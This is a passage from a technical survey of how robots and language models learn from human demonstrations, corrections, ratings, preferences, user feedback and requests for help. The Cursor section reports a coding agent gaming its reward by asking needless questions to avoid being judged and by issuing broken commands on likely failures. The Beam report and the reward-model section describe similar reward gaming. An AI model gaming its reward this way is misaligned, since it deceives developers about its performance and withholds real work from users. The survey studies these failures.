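A study with real robots supports the same conclusion, though its comparison is looser. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to fold clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. They then gave three rounds of corrections to a different version of the model, which had learned ten sub-tasks and folded clothes with 58% success. Its success rate rose to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. They mixed corrections and demonstrations equally so that the model would keep its existing skills, and collected more corrections for the sub-tasks it did badly. They do not report how many hours the corrections took, so the results do not show how much human time the corrections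 saved.

The theory assumes that the teacher's corrections are good, but people's often are not. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence write in *π∗0.6* (2025) that taking control of the robot to correct it disrupts its work, that even experts do this inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not try by itself, and the robot learns the rest from its own runs.

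One method trains a second network, alongside the robot's model, to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish its task. It labels an action "positive" if the action improves on this prediction by enough, and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always positive. The robot's model trains on all the data, including its failures, with the label as part of its input. After training, the input always includes the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that was associated with faster progress.

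The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Training on boxes took two rounds, each with 600 runs without help and 360 with human takeovers. Afterwards, the robot folded and labelled a box within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Success was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. On that task and on espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as it had after demonstrations alone. It made espresso for 13 hours in one session. On T-shirts and shorts, its success rate passed 90% after one round of practice without corrections. But a model trained on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own runs, did worse on that task than one trained on all three.

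Other recent work also finds that a reward gets more out of limited supervision. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) compares two ways of training one model on five tasks for two hours, starting from 150 demonstrations and 52% success. HG-DAgger raised success to 70% and reinforcement learning with human takeovers raised it to 88%, though each task had only ten trials. *BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and erratically in others. It holds the robot closely to the corrections only where they are consistent and lets it explore elsewhere. It averaged 91.2% on three real tasks, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods.

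Corrections can also teach the robot to recover from mistakes. In *RaC* (2025), a person first moves the robot back to a familiar situation and then shows it how to continue. This worked better than full demonstrations or HG-DAgger for hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids and packing takeout boxes. The result fits the theory well, because a robot that has learned to return to familiar situations can stop one error from leading to the next.

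All of these methods need someone ready to take the controls, which becomes expensive with many robots. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its runs and takeovers to one shared model, so a correction to one robot can help the others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses human demonstrations and takeovers only at the start. After that, people just reset the scene and mark each run as a success or failure. When a run fails, the system takes a stretch of up to three seconds from shortly before the end, finds the most similar stretches in successful runs, and trains more heavily on what the robots did there. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This can only work if some robot has already succeeded from a similar situation, so the expert teaching at the start matters. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) replaces the human corrector with coding agents, which write programs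 that demonstrate the right behaviour after a failure. According to the paper, such demonstrations can be repetitive or fit the robot's model badly, even when they complete the task.

### What the agent can learn by itself

If teaching takes much more effort than practice, the teacher should demonstrate only what the agent could not find out efficiently alone. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison built an agent and proved that this happens. Their example is a combination lock with n switches. An agent on its own may have to try 2^n settings, about a million for 20 switches, but a teacher can show it the right one in a single demonstration, or *trace*.

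The agent handles the two kinds of gap in its knowledge differently. If it could learn something by a reasonable amount of trying, it assumes the best about it and goes to look. If trying could take impossibly long, as with the lock, it assumes the worst until it learns otherwise. Before each attempt, it tells the teacher what total reward U it expects. The teacher, whose own policy earns V on average, gives a demonstration only if:

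U < V − ((k − 1)/k) × ε

Here, ε is how far below the teacher the agent may acceptably fall, and k, at least 2, sets how accurate the agent's estimates have to be. Suppose V is 10, ε is 2 and k is 2, so the threshold is 9. An agent that expects 8 gets a demonstration, because it is missing something the teacher knows how to do. An agent that expects 12 gets none, even if it is about to do badly, because it will learn by trying that its estimate was too high. The number of demonstrations therefore depends only on the agent's overly pessimistic estimates.

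Walsh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of blocks, where the agent had to learn the conditions under which each action was possible and how often it worked. The agent usually needed one demonstration to learn the conditions, and it learned the probabilities on its own. It needed another demonstration only twice in 30 trials. An agent that always assumed the worst kept needing demonstrations for several more episodes, and one without any demonstrations spent an exponentially long time exploring. In another test, the teacher hunted a monster well but ignored berries that were worth points. The agent learned to hunt from the teacher, found the berries on its own, and ended up with a better policy than the teacher's.

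The proof assumes that practice is safe and that the agent's designer knows which things it can learn by trying. Neither assumption holds for a robot that might break an espresso machine. But the division of labour resembles the one Amin and colleagues reached by experiment, in which people help with what the robot would not discover and the robot learns the rest through practice.

### Teaching language models one word at a time

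Language models also learn from demonstrations. A model writes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. *Supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning on good answers from people or from a stronger model, so it has the same problem. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if a model makes an early mistake its teacher would never make, it moves further and further from the texts it trained on, and the effect is worst in long answers. The model can also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

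*On-policy distillation* deals with this in much the same way as DAgger, which Thinking Machines, an AI company, names as an inspiration. The student model writes its own answer, and the teacher model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the resulting reward for each token as:

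reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to write it. If the student gives it 60% and the teacher gives it 90%, the reward is about +0.4.

In one example, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave the lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning would only have marked the whole answer as wrong. Turing noticed the same lack of information in rewards and punishments.

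On-policy distillation can require much less computation than training on more demonstrations or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 400,000 demonstrations, after which it scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. They estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% with more demonstrations would have taken about two million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. They also quote results from the Qwen3 developers, who started from a model at 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

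DAgger's demand on the teacher's time matters much less when the teacher is a model, which can score a whole answer in a single pass. But the teacher must already be good at the task. The method also cannot easily teach the student new facts, since the student has to write a token before the teacher can reward it. Thinking Machines gives the example of an assistant that has to know a company's internal documents. A student that has never seen them can only guess what they say, so it has to train on them first.

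The usual method also doesn't account for how each token affects later ones. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) points out that the method compares teacher and student separately at each token, whereas a version that scores the whole answer includes those effects. Thinking Machines tried giving weight to later tokens and saw no improvement, so this may matter little in practice for tasks like theirs.

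Using a model as its own teacher works poorly when answers are long. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and used that copy to teach another. All five reasoning models they tested got worse on long chains of reasoning. Even when the teaching copy had the answer, it was not a good judge of how the other copy should work towards it.

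## Training on ratings, preferences and advice in words

A teacher who demonstrates a task or corrects an agent's attempts has to know how to do the task. Judging an attempt takes less skill. Few people can fly a helicopter, even in a simulator, but many can tell whether a flight is going well. Agents can learn from these judgements and from advice in words.

### Live approval and disapproval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. From these ratings, the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

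a = arg max Ĥ(s, a)

After each rating, the agent moves its prediction for the rated action part of the way towards that rating. If the trainer gives no rating, the agent leaves the prediction unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or finished training.

Most reinforcement learning methods add up the rewards an action will lead to later. TAMER predicts only the trainer's next rating, because the trainer has already considered the action's consequences, as a chess teacher does before approving a sacrifice. The agent also needs no special method for trying new actions. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted rating eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one.

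People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and some agents act faster than that. In Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone spread each rating over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while most programs that learned alone had hardly begun to improve. But the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve their agents further. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to more complex inputs. In a game with a maximum score of 270, other methods had scored between 35 and 70 after days of training. People using Deep TAMER trained better agents within minutes.

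### When the praise fades

TAMER assumes that a rating depends only on the action and the situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted, and in the last of three rounds every dog took the same safe but indirect route. People rated the dog against its own past behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had previously walked straight across the green squares, −10.8 from those whose dog had previously taken the best route, and −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the indirect route all along.

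MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this finding. It treats a rating as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, Q is the total future reward after the action, and V is the average future reward under the agent's current policy. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the absence of a rating leaves the policy unchanged.

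Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to stay still when it sees a ball, where staying is worth 10 and moving forward is worth 0. When the robot stays half of the time, the average value, V, is 5, so staying has an advantage of 5. The advantage falls to 1 when the robot stays 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always stays. A trainer who rates actions by how much they improve on the robot's current behavior therefore gives strong praise, then weak praise, then none. Under COACH, any praise for staying strengthens the habit, and giving no praise leaves it unchanged.

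Under TAMER, weak praise can break the robot's habit of staying. The robot has learned to expect a rating of 5 for staying, but the trainer now gives it 1s. If each rating closes half of the gap, the predicted rating falls to 3 and then to 2. If the robot predicts 2.5 for moving forward, because the trainer praised that in a similar situation, it now moves, even though the trainer never disapproved of staying. Giving no ratings would have left the habit intact, because TAMER ignores silence.

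MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a real robot. They trained it with TAMER to stay when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three with TAMER. To teach one of the two that only COACH learned, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward that applied to everything it had done on the way. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the study doesn't show how well an ordinary owner would do. The proof that COACH reaches a policy that small changes cannot improve assumes that the trainer's ratings match the advantage.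 To give such ratings, the trainer has to know what the agent usually does, which they can only estimate by watching.

### Comparing two outputs

Live ratings require constant attention and a steady sense of scale. It is often easier to look at two outputs and say which is better, and the developers of most chatbots have collected judgements of this kind. They use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each output a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

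P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will prefer A. Equal scores would give an even split, and a difference of 3 would give about 95 in 100 for A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction as 2.5 and 1.5.

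If a person then chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, training narrows it, and the adjustment is 2.7 times as strong (0.73/0.27) because the model had assigned this choice a lower probability. After many comparisons, the developers usually freeze the reward model and train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

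By then, a fixed reward model stands in for the teacher's judgement and scores outputs when no person is present. It is always available and costs almost nothing to run, but it also scores outputs unlike any that people compared, and it stays the same when people's wishes change. Because training searches for high scores, it tends to find outputs that the model overrates. A TAMER agent also relies on a model of its trainer, but the trainer can see what the agent does next and disapprove. Errors in a frozen reward model's scores go uncorrected unless the developers collect more judgements from people.

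The developers of a model called Beam had to do something similar. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they trained the model on some tasks in which it had to question a simulated user, and it began to ask needless questions in other conversations. They added two automatic graders to the preference reward to penalise common ways of gaming it. One checked for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other for withheld content, such as a request for clarification in place of an answer. They weighted each penalty by how precisely it matched human labels, and the model asked needless questions less often.

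### Turning advice into a skill

A comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show what would have been better than both. Advice such as "go to the yellow door" specifies the next step, but the agent has to know what the words mean. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021) taught agents first to follow advice and then to act without it.

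In the *grounding* phase, the agent practises simple tasks while a coach gives advice, and it learns a policy q(a | s, task, advice) from rewards for following that advice. This works well for simple advice, such as a direction to walk in, but can be very slow for more abstract advice, such as a point to head for. The agent therefore uses simple advice to learn more abstract advice. The coach guides it through a task with directions, and it then learns to choose the same actions when given a distant point instead.

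In the *improvement* phase, the coach guides the agent through a new and harder task. The agent records what it did and trains on the successful runs by behaviour cloning, with the advice removed from the input. The resulting policy, π(a | s, task), works without the coach. The agent performs these demonstrations itself, so the coach only has to give advice. This helps when a person cannot easily control the agent's body, as with the simulated four-legged robot in one of the experiments.

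With scripted coaches, the most useful advice in a simple maze was a point to head for, given relative to the agent's position. On new mazes of 6 × 6 cells, agents that had learned from this advice succeeded 99% of the time without a coach, compared with 87% for agents that had learned from demonstrations and 27% for agents that had learned by reinforcement learning, all at the same stage of training. In 13 × 13 mazes, the rates were 45%, 28% and 8%. The four-legged robot did well in small mazes but never succeeded in the largest one with any type of advice.

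Watkins and colleagues also counted every piece of supervision, including what the agent needed for grounding. Across four test mazes, learning from advice took an eighth as many units of supervision as learning from demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. After four mazes, these savings had made up for the supervision used in grounding, so the method suits an agent that will learn many tasks. Each reward, keypress or piece of advice counts as one unit, although they take a person different amounts of effort to give.

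Trials with real people gave less clear results. In a grid world where agents opened doors and moved objects, two groups of three agents each received 30 minutes of human teaching. The agents that learned from advice had a slightly lower average success rate than those that learned from demonstrations, and their results varied more. An agent can also learn the wrong meaning for advice. If the coach says "open the door" only when a door is in front of the agent, the agent may learn to react to the door and ignore the words. Such errors also limited final performance, so reinforcement learning did better in some mazes when it had enough training.

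### Learning from users' replies

Current language models already have most of this grounding. They can interpret a complaint such as "I said yes or no only" without special training and can usually correct the answer straight away, so the remaining problem is making the correction last.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on users' replies to its answers. It also uses on-policy distillation, but the teacher is a copy of the same model that re-evaluates the original answer with the user's reply as added input. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the copy given the complaint assigns a much lower probability to the comma after "YES", the model learns to stop after the first word. When a reply has nothing to do with the answer,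 the two copies assign nearly the same probabilities and the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations, which another team had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five main tests. For example, its instruction-following score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on a test of general helpfulness (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its mathematics and coding score fell a little.

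Adapting to one person worked much better, at least with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the model would also adapt to a user who steered it towards unsafe behaviour, since the method has no way to distinguish good lessons from bad ones.

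Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, instead turn users' replies into comparisons between answers. They found that 26.5% of user messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations were renewed attempts that contained feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. Their model rewrites the answer that disappointed the user, and the rewrite is treated as preferred to the original. The model then trains on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses the policy itself, rather than a separate reward model, to score answers in the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer's score is β × log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)), where π_ref is the policy before training and β is a constant, so the score rises as the policy becomes more likely to write that answer than it was before training. The policy also receives a short description of the user's tastes, drawn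 from earlier conversations.

Ten people compared the trained model's answers with those of the original, Llama-3.1-8B, and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time. When a user had sent a request but no feedback, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 answers. They then used a fixed reward model, again in place of the user, to pick the best and worst answers for someone with that user's tastes.

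### Are the replies any good?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more doubtful about learning from user feedback. They found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, since some users praise a model for doing what it should have refused. They also asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. A reward model preferred rewrites that used the complaint to answers written from scratch in only 19% of cases, or 48% when the reward model could see the complaint. Training on the rewrites helped with short questions but not with long, complex ones.

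Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) say in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judges may be at fault. They put errors into good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without simulated feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On real conversations, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%, though these figures are rough because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic assessment.

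They then took the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which version was better. On real conversations, the judge chose the large model's corrected answer only 34% of the time, although it could also declare a tie. Models seem to be worse at judging the problems they cannot fix without help, which are the ones where a person's reply is most valuable.

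This is a problem for Jin and colleagues, who discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. The filter clearly removes many bad rewrites, since it raised their gain on one test from 2.5 points to 23.4. But it probably also discards some corrections that only a person could have supplied. A safer filter might check whether the rewrite does what the user asked, and leave people to judge which answer is better.

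Even a good reply may apply only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside about half of the real feedback because it concerned only one user, such as someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that reply would lead it to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. The purchasing manager's "ten days" is also specific to one user, so an agent should at most remember it for that manager.

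### Learning on the job

Some companies already train on users' reactions while a product is in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor company, updates its coding agent. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, then tests and releases it, all in about five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept 2.3% more of the retrained agent's edits and sent it 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

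The agent also learned to avoid being judged. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. At another point, the training program discarded every example with an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

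Longer tasks produce fewer reactions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes two kinds of feedback an agent might get after a job. One is a single bit, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved. The other is the full sequence of correct actions, which an expert might provide after reviewing a failed case. The single bit is much easier to obtain, but it does not show the agent how to do better.

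In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) help an agent learn more from a single piece of feedback by having it practise afterwards. A simulated user scores and comments on each finished job once. The agent then repeats the job seven times in copies of the original workspace, so the user's files stay untouched. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme based on the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, then uses it to mark the new attempts. The agent learns from the differences between these marks.

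On a series of AI research tasks scored out of 100, a small model trained this way averaged 10.7 points higher than the untrained model, but only 5.6 points higher when it trained only on its first attempts. On office tasks, it scored 4.5 points higher than the untrained model with the full method and 0.4 points lower with first attempts alone. On held-out research tasks, the method also did better than one that used the same seven extra attempts but trained token by token in light of the feedback, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

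The extra attempts help only if the marks are accurate enough. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing the best-marked of several attempts beats a single attempt, on average, if the best attempt's expected score exceeds a single attempt's by more than twice the largest marking error, ignoring any error that all the attempts share. For example, if the best of seven attempts would score 0.6 on average and a single attempt 0.4, marking errors below 0.1 are small enough. In a short test, the agent still improved when 80% of the feedback was misleading, which Tan and colleagues think is partly because the marking scheme also relies on the task and the files. Real users might mislead the agent in ways that the simulation did not include.

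An agent can also learn to predict what its user would say, much as TAMER predicts a rating. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) writes a draft, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft before showing it. It learns from the user's actual reply to the draft it shows. The user never sees the discarded drafts, so a simulated user replies to them after the conversation, but training with real people would lack those replies.

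The table below compares these signals. Its last row adds the demonstrations and corrections from the previous section.

| Signal | Cost to the teacher | Information it carries | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rating | Constant attention, but little skill | How good the last moment of behaviour was | Agent treats fading praise as a lower rating and unlearns a habit |
| Choice between two outputs | Reading both, at any convenient time | At most one bit per choice | Policy exploits errors in the frozen reward model |
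| Advice during a task | A few directions per attempt, after grounding | What to do next | Agent misunderstands the advice and trains on the result |
| User's reply in words | Almost none, since the user would write it anyway | What was wrong, and often how to fix it | Reply applies to one user only, or a model judge misses its value |
| Reactions during use, such as keeping an edit | None | Whether the result was useful | Agent avoids actions that could count against it |
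| One verdict on a finished job | One look at the result | Whether the whole job succeeded | Agent never sees a better attempt |
| Demonstration or correction | Time, and the skill to do the task | The right actions, step by step | Agent copies the teacher's flaws, or meets situations the teacher never showed |

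## Estimating whether the agent can manage alone

However people teach an agent, it will meet situations that its lessons did not cover. To ask for help only in those situations, it must estimate its own chance of getting the task right. That chance can be low for several reasons, and a teacher's answer does not fix all of them.

### What the agent is missing

An agent may not know what the person wants, may lack a fact about the world, or may lack the skill to do the task. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) let a simulated robot make three kinds of request that roughly match these gaps. Suppose the robot has to find a rice cooker but doesn't know what one is. It can ask about its goal and learn that the cooker is in the kitchen next to a sink. It can ask where it is now and learn that it is in the living room.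 Or it can ask for an easier task that brings it closer to the cooker, such as finding the statue in the hallway.

The robot learned by trial and error which request would help most at each point. In places it had never seen, it succeeded up to seven times as often with help as without. It also beat a robot that had perfect descriptions of its surroundings and goal but could not ask for easier tasks, so it needed more than information.

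If the agent does not know what the person wants, a one-sentence explanation is usually enough, and often only that person can give it. A teacher can also supply a missing fact, but the agent may be able to look it up. A missing skill is harder to supply, because telling a robot which cup to pick up does not teach it to grip cups. Giving the robot an easier task can avoid the problem once, but to learn the skill it needs demonstrations or corrections, and then training.

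Statisticians usually divide uncertainty differently, into *epistemic* uncertainty, which shrinks with more information, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) notes that this division breaks down when an agent can ask questions. The purchasing agent cannot work out its manager's deadline by thinking longer, but it could find out by sending one message, so the same uncertainty could be classed as either kind.

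A single confidence figure also doesn't show whether the agent is unsure how to act or the request is missing information. Matsnev therefore has the agent report, at every step, both how confident it is in its next action and how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks the user only when the incompleteness score passes a threshold. On household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this raised the F1 score by 73% over a single confidence figure, averaged across five language models. The F1 score here combines how often the agent asks when it needs to and how often its questions are necessary.

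*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates the gaps by having the agent consider several interpretations of the request. If different interpretations call for different actions, the agent asks the user. If it would still be unsure after settling on one interpretation, it checks the world instead. The purchasing agent would choose different suppliers for limits of 6 and 14 days, so it should ask the user which limit applies. If it knew the limit but doubted a price, it should reread the quote.

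### Disagreement and distance from familiar data

One way to detect situations that the demonstrations don't cover is to train several copies of a policy on the same demonstrations and compare their actions. The copies tend to agree in situations like those in the demonstrations and disagree elsewhere. Suppose five copies of a driving policy output steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees. Their average is 10 and their variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.4. On an unfamiliar road, they might output −20, 5, 10, 25 and 30 degrees. The average is still 10, but the variance is 310, so the car should hand over control.

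Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used ten networks in this way while training a policy to balance a simulated pendulum. The learner acts only if the variance among the networks' actions, which they call *doubt*, is below one threshold and the average action is close enough to the expert's. The second check needs the expert's action, so it works only with a teacher present. The first works without one, but it relies on the assumption that experts avoid danger, which would make unfamiliar situations more dangerous on average. The designer also has to choose the doubt threshold, though *HG-DAgger* (2018) learns it from the doubt recorded when a person decides to take over.

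Some familiar situations are also dangerous. A robot that feeds someone may have brought a spoon to a person's mouth many times, but a small error there can still cause harm. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a second estimate, *risk*, which is 1 minus the robot's predicted chance of reaching its goal, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help if either novelty (the copies' disagreement) or risk is too high.

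The person sets both thresholds by stating how often the robot may interrupt. If the limit is 1% of steps, each threshold is the value that only 1% of the robot's earlier situations exceeded. In practice, novelty triggered a switch to human control in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, so the two thresholds together can cause nearly twice as many interruptions as the person allowed.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with both estimates, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 49 with either estimate removed, and in 57 when the person chose when to step in. Extra teaching may explain part of the gap between 73 and 57, because the person performed about 44 actions per training run with both estimates and 20 when choosing when to step in. The benefit was clearer in a study with ten people supervising three robots.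 With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and people took over less often.

Training many copies of a large robot model would be expensive. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, use a single model and measure how far a new situation lies from familiar ones:

1. They take the list of numbers with which the model represents the camera image and the instruction, and compress it to 64 numbers.
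2. They fit three clusters to the representations of situations that led to success.
3. For a new situation, they measure the distance to the nearest cluster, relative to how spread out that cluster is. With one number instead of 64, this would be |x − mean| / standard deviation, so a value of 16 would be 3 units from a cluster with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.
4. A small network turns the distance into a decision to act, think further or stop.

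If the decision is to think, the model describes the scene, adds the description to its instruction and measures the distance again. If the situation still looks unfamiliar, the robot stops. The method's decisions achieved an F1 score of up to 87.5%, and 83% with a twentieth of the training data. But it checks only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot detect problems that arise once the robot is moving.

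### Keeping every plausible option

Distances and variances are on arbitrary scales, so someone has to decide how much is too much. *Conformal prediction* sets the cut-off from a target error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. People collect N example situations and mark the right action in each.
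2. For each example, a language model proposes four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a probability to every option. The example's score is 1 minus the probability of the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The designer chooses an error rate ε, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
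4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q̂ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one. If the person says "the plastic bowl" and its probability rises to 0.93, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

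The 90th position works because the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a kitchen test, the robot still met the target success rate when planning with GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

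The guarantee is an average over situations and over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a worse cut-off. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter setting, which gave them 99% confidence of meeting their target. Even then, if one case in five is ambiguous, a robot could get half of the ambiguous cases wrong and still meet a 90% target by getting every clear case right. The guarantee also does not set a separate limit on errors among the actions the robot takes without asking. If it asks in 60 cases out of 100, all ten permitted errors could fall among the other 40, an error rate of 25%.

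It also assumes that the robot sees the objects correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it completed the task in 51%.

*INSIGHT* (2025) notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the examples and the new situations come from the same distribution, which a change in the objects or their positions can violate. A general-purpose agent will meet such changes often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the number of questions, by training the planner to produce more sets with a single option.

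*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a later system that also allows for skills the robot lacks. The robot samples ten possible movement sequences and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, adds "none of the above", and applies a conformal cut-off to the list. If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls, and later trains on the correction.

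The model's first probabilities can be badly wrong. When a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand" and all ten sequences lead to the right-hand hole, the model tends to pick that hole, even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model list the possible meanings of the request first, which leaves some probability for "none of the above".

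In a task with a cup, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps with the new system, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in and 16% when disagreement among copies triggered the handover. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, though, because it counts each spoken question as a single step. Disagreement can overstate the need for help because there may be several good ways to grasp a cup. Amir and colleagues saw the same problem in Pac-Man.

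### Updating the estimate during the work

KnowNo checks its options before each action. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a language model that can call for help in the middle of an answer. A small model starts the task, keeps updating its estimated chance of success, and passes its work to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low. The stronger model acts as the teacher, but the same calculation would apply if the teacher were a person.

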